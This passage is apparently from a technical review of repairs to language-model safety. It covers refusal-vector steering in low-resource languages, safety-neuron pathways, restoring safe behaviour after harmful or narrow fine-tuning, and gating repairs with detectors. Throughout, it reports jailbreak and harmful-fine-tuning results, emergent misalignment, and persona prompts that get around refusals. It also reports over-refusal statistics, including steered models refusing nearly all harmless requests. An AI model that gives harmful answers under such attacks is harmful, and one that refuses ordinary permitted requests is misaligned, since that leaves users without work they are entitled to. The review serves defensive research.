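Cheng and colleagues traced how refusal vectors work in three models with two to eight billion parameters. They ran each model on the same prompt with and without the vector. At each point in the reply where the two runs would have produced different words, they used attribution patching to score every connection after the layer where they added the vector. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect.

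In two of the models, an averaged vector and two trained ones pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but acted through nearly the same circuit. For any two of the vectors' circuits, the larger contained about 90% or more of the smaller. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the other vectors, while random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10%.

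The vector acts mainly on what attention heads copy, not on where they look. This is clearest in the tests where Cheng and colleagues used it to make the models refuse harmless instructions:

| Harmless instructions refused | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the vector | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| With the vector, attention weights held fixed | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| With the vector, copied content held fixed | 43% | 1% | 51% |

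The first row also shows a problem for repair. A strong enough refusal vector makes a model refuse almost everything, so a fall in compliance with harmful requests doesn't show that the model recognises them better. Showing that also requires measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests in the same language.

### Adding the refusal signal at run time

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, did measure both. The method takes the refusal direction $\hat v$ from English prompts and, at one layer, raises each activation's component along it to a minimum $\alpha$:

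$$h' = h + \max\big(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot\hat v\big)\,\hat v.$$

The formula doesn't change the activation when a request already produces a strong refusal signal. It adds the most where the signal is weakest, and that includes harmless requests. If a harmful and a harmless request both start below $\alpha$, their activations have exactly the same component along $\hat v$ after this step. Any remaining difference in how the model responds to them must come from the rest of the activation.

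At the highest strength tested on Qwen2.5-7B, the results varied greatly between languages:

| Language | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

In Igala and Igbo, the repaired model distinguished harmful from harmless requests fairly well. In Hausa and Swahili, it refused both at nearly the same rate, so the repair had mostly made it refuse more in those two languages. Llama 3 8B refused between 96% and 100% of harmless requests in each of the six languages.

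To reduce this damage in Llama, Faruna replaced the averaged direction with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 62 points in Igala and 70 in Igbo. Faruna did not count refusals of harmless requests in this version, but inferred that they stayed low when the output probabilities changed by less than a set limit. The changes for Igala and Igbo exceeded that limit.

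The study has other weaknesses. Some of the gains reported for the averaged direction in Llama are impossible, such as an 80-point gain in Igbo from a starting rate of 30%. When Faruna checked 128 replies by hand, most of the apparent refusals from the smaller models said only that the model was unsure of the language. Llama 3.1 70B refused every harmful request in Yoruba and Igala, and most of its replies that Faruna checked were real refusals, but Faruna did not count how many harmless requests it refused.

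### A permanent edit and its transfer to Arabic

One can also build the refusal direction into the weights. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, did this with a rank-one edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^{\top}.$$

Here $\hat s$ is the refusal direction, computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $x$, the edited matrix adds $\alpha(\bar w^{\top}x)\,\hat s$ to its usual output, where $\bar w^{\top}x$ is the average of the numbers in that output. The formula doesn't detect harm, and the added term reverses direction when this average is negative, so the argument for the edit depends on its measured results.

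| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% |

The edit had the worst side effects in the two smallest models. The harmless requests were everyday instructions, which are easier to recognise as harmless than questions that merely sound dangerous.

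Abu Shairah and colleagues repeated the experiment with Arabic translations. An edit made with the English direction raised refusals of harmful Arabic requests from 71.8% to 86.7% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 34.6% to 77.8% in Yi-6B. In Yi, a direction computed from Arabic raised Arabic refusals only to 50.9%, although it raised English refusals to 100%. Yi refused few harmful Arabic requests before the edit, so its Arabic activations may have contained too little of the refusal signal to estimate the direction well. The researchers did not report how many harmless Arabic requests the edited models refused.

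These gains conflict with Faruna's conclusion that English directions make models less safe in Arabic because the two languages represent safety differently. Faruna's result may instead come from how the tests were run. Without any repair, Qwen2.5-7B refused 98% of harmful Arabic requests in Abu Shairah and colleagues' tests and about 84% in Wang and colleagues', but only 11% in Faruna's. The prompts differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Faruna also used an unusually strong penalty on repeated words, which may have garbled the model's replies. Until someone reproduces the low starting rate, the Arabic failure is weak evidence that the model represents safety differently in the two languages.

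### Linking safety neurons into pathways

Another approach is to train the parts of the model that already turn recognised harm into a refusal, rather than push every request towards refusal. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified neurons that matter for refusal in both English and another language, then trained only the English safety neurons on matching examples in several languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Miao, Qiu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CORAL, extended this from single neurons to the connections between them. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in English and nine other languages.

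1. Find the safety neurons. For each language, run the model on 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with answers. Score each MLP neuron by its activation and gradient, which together estimate how much it contributes to the reply. Keep neurons that are in the top 3% of their layer for refusals but not for ordinary answers.
2. Link neurons that are active together. Compute the correlation between safety neurons in neighbouring layers across many requests. Keep a link if the correlation is statistically significant and clearly stronger for harmful requests than for ordinary ones.
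3. Link neurons that affect each other. Set neuron $i$ to its average value on ordinary requests and measure how far the activation $a_j$ of a safety neuron in the next layer moves:

$$\Delta_{i\to j}=\mathbb E\,\big|a_j-a_j^{\,(i\ \text{changed})}\big|.$$

The link stays if this change is at least two standard deviations above the average effect of changing other randomly chosen neurons, and at least 5% of neuron $j$'s usual activation.

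4. Combine both kinds of link into a pathway $\mathcal P_\lambda$ for each language $\lambda$. The part it shares with English is $\mathcal P_\lambda^{\star}=\mathcal P_\lambda\cap\mathcal P_{\text{English}}$.

These pathways are collections of links between neighbouring layers and don't necessarily form a complete route from request to refusal. They also leave out attention heads, the only parts that can carry information from the request to the reply. This omission matters because Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors work largely through what the heads copy. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they were looking for a pathway sufficient to improve refusal and did not try to reconstruct the whole mechanism.

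To check that the pathways matter, the researchers disabled them and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, in the languages other than English. On AdvBench-x, a set of translated requests, disabling the shared part raised attack success from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen and from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama. Disabling the same number of random units barely changed it (32.3% in Qwen and 31.2% in Llama).

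Most random units have little to do with refusal, so Miao and colleagues also tested safety neurons outside the pathways that had similar importance scores. In Qwen, disabling these raised attack success by 9.3 points, compared with 61.1 for the pathway neurons. This is good evidence that the links reflect something not captured by the scores for single neurons. It is less clear how much each part of a pathway contributes, because disabling Qwen's full pathways did less damage than disabling the shared part alone (82.7% compared with 91.7%).

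### Training the English pathway

For the repair, Miao and colleagues collected harmful English requests with suitable refusals and translated both into the other languages. They trained the model to produce the refusals but changed only the weights belonging to the English pathway:

$$\theta' = \theta-\eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla_\theta L\big),$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ sets the step size, and the mask $m$ is 1 for weights in the English pathway and 0 for all others. The mask selects between 0.46% and 0.71% of the weights, and no attention head changes.

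| Model | Weights trained | Attack success on AdvBench-x | Attack success on MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46% | 3.80% → 0.19% | 12.32% → 2.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71% | 24.39% → 1.00% | 34.92% → 4.58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59% | 14.42% or 22.79% → 1.82% | 15.17% or 28.11% → 8.29% |

The Gemma and Llama figures are averages over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. For Qwen, the paper gives two different starting rates on each test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Llama improved most in the languages where it had been weakest. On AdvBench-x, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. The method did better than standard training methods in most comparisons, and slightly better on average than training the English safety neurons from *Who Transfers Safety?*.

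The training data included refusals in each language tested, so the gains needn't come from English. Miao and colleagues' own analysis makes this clear. To a first approximation, the loss in another language changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{other}}\approx-\eta\big(\nabla L_{\text{other}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{English}}+\beta\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{other}}\rVert^2\big),$$

where the gradients cover the shared weights and $\beta$ is the weight given to examples in the other language. The first term is the help from English. The second comes from training on the other language directly, and it lowers the loss even if English contributes nothing.

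Two further experiments separate these effects. When the researchers left one language at a time out of Gemma's training, average attack success in the missing language still fell. On AdvBench-x it was 0.66%, compared with 3.66% before the repair, and on MultiJail it was 3.87%, compared with 10.10%. Refusal training therefore carries over to new languages in this model. Training on English alone also worked well in Gemma, reducing the averages to 1.16% on AdvBench-x and 3.87% on MultiJail. In Qwen, it left attack success on MultiJail at 23.4%, just below the higher of the two starting rates and above the lower one.

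On MultiJail, with a wider set of languages, the choice of weights to train mattered more in Gemma and Qwen than in Llama. In Gemma, training the pathway reduced attack success from 10.9% to 2.5%, while training the same number of random units reduced it only to 9.6%. In Qwen, training the pathway reduced it from 28.1% to 8.3%, and training random units only to 26.9%. In Llama, training random units reduced it from 31.9% to 9.0%, about 85% of the improvement from training the pathway.

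Linking the neurons made little difference in Gemma, where training all the safety neurons did nearly as well (2.86% compared with 2.29% on MultiJail). The difference in Qwen was much larger (23.7% compared with 8.3%) but is hard to explain. Training only the units linked by shared activity gave 23.5%. Adding the few hundred units found by the other method cut this to 8.3%, even though the full set of safety neurons, which gave 23.7%, already contains all of these units. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether this pattern is real.

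The measurements are also least reliable in the languages that improved most. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a separate safety model's 97% of the time in English but only 65% in Swahili and 67% in Bengali. In a check of 1,000 replies, people agreed with GPT-4o over 86% of the time on average. Judging errors can't easily explain Llama's fall from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili, but they could well explain differences of one or two percentage points between methods.

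### Refusals of harmless requests

Miao and colleagues tested their repaired models on XSTest, a set of harmless English questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. No model refused more than 0.6% of general knowledge questions in several languages.

XSTest doesn't measure how the models respond to Bengali or Swahili questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Training changed the models' behaviour most in those languages. The general knowledge questions don't measure this either, because few of them resemble a harmful request.

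Neuwinger and colleagues offer a better test. They turned harmful requests into templates, translated these, and filled the gaps with harmful or harmless words. A model that refuses because of a sentence's general form will refuse both versions. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to under 1% of the harmful versions but refused 32% of the harmless ones in one set and 45% in another. Qwen3.5-27B was about as safe but refused only 3.5% and 17% of the harmless ones. These refusal rates may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. Still, Qwen's results show that a model can be this safe without refusing a third of harmless requests.

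### When there is a mechanism to reach

How far the English mechanism is available in languages with little training data is disputed. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with seven to eight billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language $\ell$, the researchers computed the difference $r_\ell$ between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how much of the English direction it contained:

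$$\text{retained}=\frac{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{English}}}\times100\%.$$

In the middle layer they report, it was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results, so unfamiliar local references weren't the main problem.

This can be consistent with the parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found, because a model can have the same refusal direction in every language and still seldom use it in Hausa. The two studies averaged over different sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues first removed harmful requests that didn't make the model lean towards refusing, so they measured what refusal looks like in each language when it happens. Oppong and colleagues averaged over all the harmful prompts, including those the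 model had no tendency to refuse.

That would also explain why adding the English vector can produce refusals in a language whose harmful requests hardly activate the refusal mechanism on their own. Oppong and colleagues measured activations without changing them, which they note can't establish a cause. They also warn that the models split Amharic words into many small tokens, which may distort the activations before any refusal mechanism operates.

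In Ivanova's tests, the unrepaired Qwen2.5-14B complied with about 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English vector lowered these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%, so the refusal mechanism could still be partly triggered in Bashkir and Tajik. However, vectors computed from those two languages had no reliable effect on refusal in any language. Ivanova also found that the model barely separated harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir and Tajik, with silhouette scores of 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.36 for English. A repair that depends on the model recognising harm would therefore probably work poorly in these two languages.

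A similar problem can arise in English. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested models that had been fine-tuned by their developers not to refuse. In one, building the model's own refusal direction into its weights lowered refusals of harmful requests from 50% to 34%. The researchers then used a system prompt to instruct the model to refuse such requests, and recomputed the direction. When they built in the new direction and removed the prompt, the model refused 86% of harmful requests. The refusal mechanism had survived, but it had to be active for the researchers to find its direction. An instruction to refuse might also help researchers extract a better direction from requests in Bashkir or Tajik, if the model understands those requests well enough to follow the instruction.

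A model may not understand a harmful request in another language. Oppong and colleagues describe a fluent Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. The model evidently understood what the user wanted, so connecting such requests to its refusal mechanism could help. In Twi, one model copied the prompt or inserted Bible verses, and the others also understood the language poorly. Improving refusal in Twi probably has to start with more training in Twi.

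## Restoring behaviour displaced by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow task can make it unsafe far outside that task. For example, a model trained on several thousand examples of bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so it may override the mechanisms that produced the safe behaviour without removing them.

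To test this, a researcher can use the model from before fine-tuning as the donor, running both models on the same prompt and copying an activation from the original into the fine-tuned one. Because the prompt is the same, any difference between the two models' activations comes from the fine-tuning. The copy can work only if the fine-tuned model still represents information in much the same form as the original.

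### Mechanisms that survive fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced copying activations between models to explain an improvement, not to repair a fault. They told Llama-7B which object was in each of seven boxes and asked what one box contained. The model answered 66% of these questions correctly, and a circuit of 72 attention heads did equally well alone. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%. Their same 72 heads alone scored 72–73%, while random circuits of the same size scored about 1%. The fine-tuned models' own circuits had about 175 heads and contained most of the original circuit. When the researchers replaced the outputs of Llama-7B's heads that fetch the object's name with the corresponding outputs from a fine-tuned model, Llama-7B gained the whole improvement.

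A later study, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), found more reorganisation. Fine-tuning added and removed many connections, mostly in the middle layers, and hardly changed the early layers. But the study counted only connections whose estimated importance was in the top 5%, so a small change in that estimate could add a connection to the count or remove it.

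Fine-tuning improved object tracking. To find out whether a behaviour that fine-tuning suppressed also survives, one has to restore that behaviour.

### Copying a few attention heads back

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations of extreme sports. For each version, they subtracted the average activation over 50 aligned answers from the average over 50 misaligned answers to the same questions to get a direction. They then copied one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 in that direction. Of the five heads with the largest effect in each version, three were the same in all three versions.

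To repair the fine-tuned model, they reversed the direction of copying. As it wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of the five heads at every token with those from the original model.

| Training subject | Misaligned answers, unrepaired | Five selected heads copied | Random heads from the same layers copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
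| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The repaired models wrote at least as many coherent answers as before. Each figure for the selected heads comes from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and for the medical model the advantage over random heads could be as small as 1.7 points. Copying a head's output also undoes the effects of earlier changes in the network, so these results don't show that fine-tuning altered the selected heads themselves.

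An exploratory experiment, which its author published as a forum post in 2026, applied the same idea to Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The author divided the model into 1,008 units, namely its 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons, and searched them in four steps:

1. Rank the units by how much fine-tuning changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each of these alone from the original model. Keep those that clearly strengthen the preference for safe answers to multiple-choice medical questions.
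3. Score the remaining units on general science questions as well, to find those that affect the model more broadly.
4. Combine units one at a time, starting with the best. Keep each addition only if the medical score improves and the science score stays within a set limit, which serves as a guardrail.

The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. Each version of the model then wrote answers to 36 new medical questions, and another language model rated the answers without being shown which version wrote each one.

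| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, unrepaired | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The direction in the last row is the average difference between the two models' activations on medical prompts. Removing it helped much less than copying the heads. It also helped less than putting three safe example answers in the prompt, which produced 23 safe answers. A single direction may capture only part of a change that fine-tuning spread over many components.

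The author repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B. At first it stopped after five units and barely changed the answers, because the guardrail's limit had suited Qwen's scores but was too strict for Llama's. After the author had tried 13 settings, the search selected 14 units, which raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama. The search worked equally well with the guardrail off. These counts are noisy, since on the same 30 questions the repaired Qwen gave 25 safe answers and the original Qwen only 22.

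With 27 safe answers out of 36, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 59% and 86%. The experiment also used only one random seed. Its first step is puzzling because the author says fine-tuning changed only MLP weights, so no attention head should have reached the top 200. The author also found that the units whose weights changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour most, so the filter may have discarded better candidates.

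The repair requires keeping both the original and the fine-tuned model in memory and running both on every token. Anyone who can do that could use the original model instead, unless the fine-tuning also taught something useful. This experiment couldn't test that case because the fine-tuning had taught only bad advice.

### When scores and written answers disagree

The 17-head experiment also tested whether adding the direction to the original model's activations would install the bad behaviour. It did so on the multiple-choice questions, where the model's preference for the safe answer, measured as a difference in logits, fell from 25.1 to −0.2. A random direction of the same size lowered it only to 19.9.

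Most of the apparent success was a change in scores that hardly affected the model's written answers. Out of 15 answers in each case, the original model gave 14 safe ones without any change, 9 with the direction added and 12 with the random direction. Only two of the answers with the direction added were unsafe, compared with one with the random direction.

The same measure understated the repair. Copying the 17 heads raised the logit difference to 14.2, just over half of the original model's 25.6, although the written answers were almost as safe as the original's. Copying them also raised the logit difference on the unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for 17 random units, so part of the medical gain on this measure may come from strengthening right answers in general. According to *PatchBench* (2026), patching studies often rely on logit differences and shifts in probability,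 so evaluations of other published repairs may have the same weakness.

The author suggests that fine-tuning outweighed the safe behaviour without building a compact new mechanism. The safe behaviour could then be restored, but there would be no compact mechanism to copy to install the fine-tuned behaviour. However, copying a larger part of the model's internal state does install it.

### Copying the processed prompt

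When a transformer generates a new token, its attention heads read vectors called keys and values that they computed for earlier tokens. The model stores these in the KV cache, which in an ordinary transformer is the only way earlier tokens influence later ones. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the cache between original and fine-tuned models in both directions. They used three models with four to eight billion parameters and trained each separately on 12 tasks.

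The original Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when it used the cache from a medical fine-tune for both the prompt and the answer. It never did so with its own cache, and the fine-tuned model did so 7.2% of the time. A single direction may therefore have failed to install bad advice because it carries too little information.

Copying the cache in the other direction removed most of the misalignment. It also reduced sycophancy, though sometimes only when the copy included the answer as well as the prompt. Skills such as extracting records from text or converting Hungarian spelling into pronunciation mostly survived when only the prompt's cache was copied. A repair should remove side effects while preserving skills, but no single model tested both because each had learned only one task. When the answer's cache was copied too, 17–41% of the outputs collapsed into repetition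 on a task that required translating sentences into a formal structure.

The method also works less well after more intensive training. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5-7B to always answer in German. The original model's cache completely removed this behaviour when they trained with LoRA at their usual learning rate, but at ten times that rate, 64% of answers were still in German. When they trained all the weights, the behaviour persisted to a similar degree at about one-eighth of the learning rate needed with LoRA. Misalignment was easier to remove, falling from 5–8% to at most 2% in the fully fine-tuned models they tested.

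*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a stronger intervention on a model that had become misaligned despite a training method designed to prevent it. About 32% of the model's answers were misaligned. Replacing its layer 20 activation with the original model's for each token it generated reduced this to 0%, and the answers stayed coherent. But this overwrites most of what the earlier layers contributed to each of those tokens, so it would probably also remove the effects of useful training in those layers.

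### Are narrowly trained models too easy to repair?

These copying experiments all used models trained on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives reason to doubt that such models are typical. It covers 33 models, including bad-medical-advice versions of the Qwen and Llama models used in the 17-head experiment.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The difference still revealed what the model had learned in fine-tuning. When they added it to the activations of a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

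The researchers suspect that the models overfit to a theme shared by all the training examples. Removing the difference made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the difference, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

A shift that is present on every prompt is easy to target with a repair, but broader training may not produce such a shift. Loos and Eberle's results add to this concern, because much of the effect of copying the cache came from a few positions, such as the last token of the prompt, where the tokens were identical in every training example. Repeating the head-copying experiments on models trained with mixed data would show how much their success depends on narrow training.

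### Recovering safety through the weights

Weight-based repairs avoid running two models at once. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned damaged models on a single extra example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant refuses. They trained on it ten times and measured attack success:

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After the one-example repair |
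|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with training on writing database queries, and it lowered scores on those queries by at most 0.2 points. It therefore removed the damage while keeping a useful skill, which the 17-head experiment did not test.

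One refusal can't teach a model to recognise many different kinds of harmful request, so the models probably still recognised them but had stopped acting on that recognition. Alternatively, the repair may have made them refuse anything that sounds dangerous, and the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues list don't measure refusals of harmless requests.

Their explanation for why one example is enough concerns the gradient, the change in the weights that the example calls for. They split the gradient of each weight matrix into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ and computed the share held by the strongest $k$:

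$$E(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

The strongest 20 directions held 86–95%, depending on the model. They also overlapped closely with the directions for a set of 256 refusals, so one refusal changes the weights in much the same way as many refusals do.

The one-example repair did much worse in Li, He and colleagues (2026), *TRACE*, where fine-tuning had changed every weight. After repair, Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 100% of harmful requests if it had been fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, but to only 67% after fine-tuning on 500 and 13% after 1,000. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 36%, 53% and 2%, in the same order. Zhang and colleagues had found that the number of harmful examples didn't matter. The sets in *TRACE* also differed in content, so size alone may not explain the failures, but they show that the repair isn't reliable after every kind of fine-tuning.

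TRACE, the alternative that Li and colleagues propose, produces one patch that a company can reuse on all its customers' versions of a model. Training alternates between two steps. The first damages a copy of the model, $\theta$, a little further with harmful and ordinary examples. The second holds that copy fixed and trains a small patch, $\phi$, to restore refusals while preserving ordinary answers:

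$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{t-1};\ \text{harmful},\ \text{ordinary}),$$

$$\phi_t=\phi_{t-1}-\eta_\phi\nabla_\phi L(\theta_t+\phi_{t-1};\ \text{refusals},\ \text{ordinary}).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and each $\eta$ is a learning rate. The patch therefore has to work at many stages of damage. Applying the finished patch to a customer's model took 0.41 seconds.

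After repair, both models responded safely to every harmful request, whichever of the three harmful datasets they had been fine-tuned on. When the customer's data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, at least 94% of responses were safe, and scores on the task changed by no more than 1.7 points. Training the patches on gradually increasing damage was essential. Only 16% of responses were safe with patches trained solely on the undamaged model, and 9% with patches trained solely on the most damaged state, compared with about 10% without repair.

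The size of the improvement depends heavily on which judge measures it. For unrepaired models trained on the 500-example set, a safety classifier rated at most 10% of responses safe. A second judge, which scored refusals directly, found that one of these models already refused 58% of harmful requests. Both judges rated the repaired models highly, with refusal rates of 94% or more.

TRACE gives weaker evidence that the original safety mechanism survived than the one-example repair does, because its patch was trained on 5,000 harmful requests and could have formed a new mechanism. The patch learned to answer all of them with the same refusal sentence, and Li and colleagues leave the problem of excessive refusal to later work.

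### Keeping a model close to its assistant persona

A model can also lose its safe behaviour without any fine-tuning, when a conversation draws it into another role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions both normally and while playing 275 characters. They subtracted the average activation in character from the average for normal answers, which gave a direction pointing towards the model's usual assistant persona. Then, at several layers, they kept each activation's component along this direction from falling below a minimum, the same rule Faruna used with the refusal direction. This needs no second model, because the direction comes from the model's own answers.

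In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, the rule cut harmful responses to prompts that used a persona to get around refusals by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The figure is probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the minimum. In one long conversation, the unmodified Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they had awakened an AI. With the minimum in place, the model replied more cautiously to the same messages.

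Distance from the assistant persona correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn ($r=0.39$ to $0.52$). Playing an angel took a model about as far from the assistant as playing a demon, although the demon role led to more harmful answers. The rule could therefore also restrain harmless role-play, which none of the four ability tests measured. The rule doesn't prevent all role-play, though. When a user asked Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, the modified model still took the part, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

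The experiments covered ordinary chat models, not models that fine-tuning had made unsafe. Computing the direction and the minimum from the original model would probably be better for repairing an unsafe one, because the fine-tuned model's normal answers may already be far from the persona the repair is meant to restore.

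## Damage to other behaviour and failure outside the test conditions

Researchers usually develop a repair on inputs that the model gets wrong. In use, the repair also acts on inputs that the model gets right, and it can break some of those answers. Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly. If a repair corrects a share $r$ of the wrong answers and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

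$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,b.$$

The more accurate a model already is, the smaller the share of right answers a repair can break before it lowers overall accuracy. If the model gets 90% of answers right ($p=0.9$) and the repair fixes 30% of the wrong ones ($r=0.3$), the fixes add 3 points of accuracy, so breaking more than 3.3% of the right answers makes the model worse. At $p=0.5$ and the same $r$, the repair could break almost 30% of the right answers and still help.

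In Tai's experiment with Qwen, inserting an activation from an unrelated problem corrected 55% of the wrong answers caused by a riddle, but it also made 3 of 20 right answers to plain problems wrong. If these rates held generally, using the repair on every prompt would correct more answers than it spoiled only if more than about 21% of prompts failed in this way.

The formula gives equal weight to a corrected answer and a broken one, which may be wrong for safety repairs. Suppose one request in 1,000 would get a harmful answer. A repair that prevents half of these but makes the model refuse 1% of harmless requests causes about 20 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harmful answers are.

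### Repairing only when a detector predicts a failure

A gated intervention applies the repair only when a detector predicts that the model is about to fail. If the detector flags a share $s$ of the wrong answers and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the right ones, the change becomes

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,s\,r-p\,f\,b,$$

where $r$ and $b$ now refer to flagged answers only. With $p=0.9$, $r=0.3$, $s=0.6$ and $f=0.05$, the repair could break up to 40% of the right answers it touches before the model got worse. But the missed errors limit the gain to 1.8 points, down from 3.

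Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Just before the model wrote its final answer, a linear classifier used its activations to predict whether the answer would be wrong. They then tested six ways of making the model reason for longer. Four inserted text, such as "Wait, let me double check." The other two added a steering vector that pointed away from the end of the reasoning.

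| Intervention | Change in accuracy, every solution | Change in accuracy, flagged solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| Insert another step marker | −1.59 points | +0.91 |
| Insert "Let me double-check" | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert "Wait" | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Insert "Hmm" | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Steer the last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Steer five middle layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

The detector flagged 12.3% of the solutions, or about 162, of which 90 were wrong and about 72 were right. Inserting a step marker corrected 26 of the wrong ones and broke 14 of the right ones, a net gain of 12 problems, or the 0.91 points in the table. Without the detector, the same insertion caused a net loss of 21 problems, so it must have lost about 33 among the solutions the detector did not flag.

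Gating therefore removed nearly all the harm from a harmful intervention. There is much weaker evidence that it improves a repair to the model's internal computation. The large losses all came from inserted text, while the steering vectors helped slightly even without a detector. With gating, the steered model solved only four or five more problems.

A detector can also fail outside its test conditions. A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Sun and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.87 on GSM8K, but only 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.64 on general knowledge questions. Its AUC fell to 0.60 on GSM8K problems when the prompt no longer asked for numbered steps. Detectors that used only the first two or three steps scored about 0.63, so the model has to write most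 of the solution before its activations give a useful warning.

Sun and colleagues also tried correcting solutions as the model wrote them. They averaged the activations at each step over correct solutions to get a typical path. When a new solution strayed too far from this path, in one step or cumulatively, they pushed the activation back towards it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on problems with seven. At least 97% of the answers that were already right stayed right. These percentages fit groups of 171 and 65 problems, so the gains amount to about 13 and 5 problems. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer, which are the majority.

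### Checking individual heads at every token

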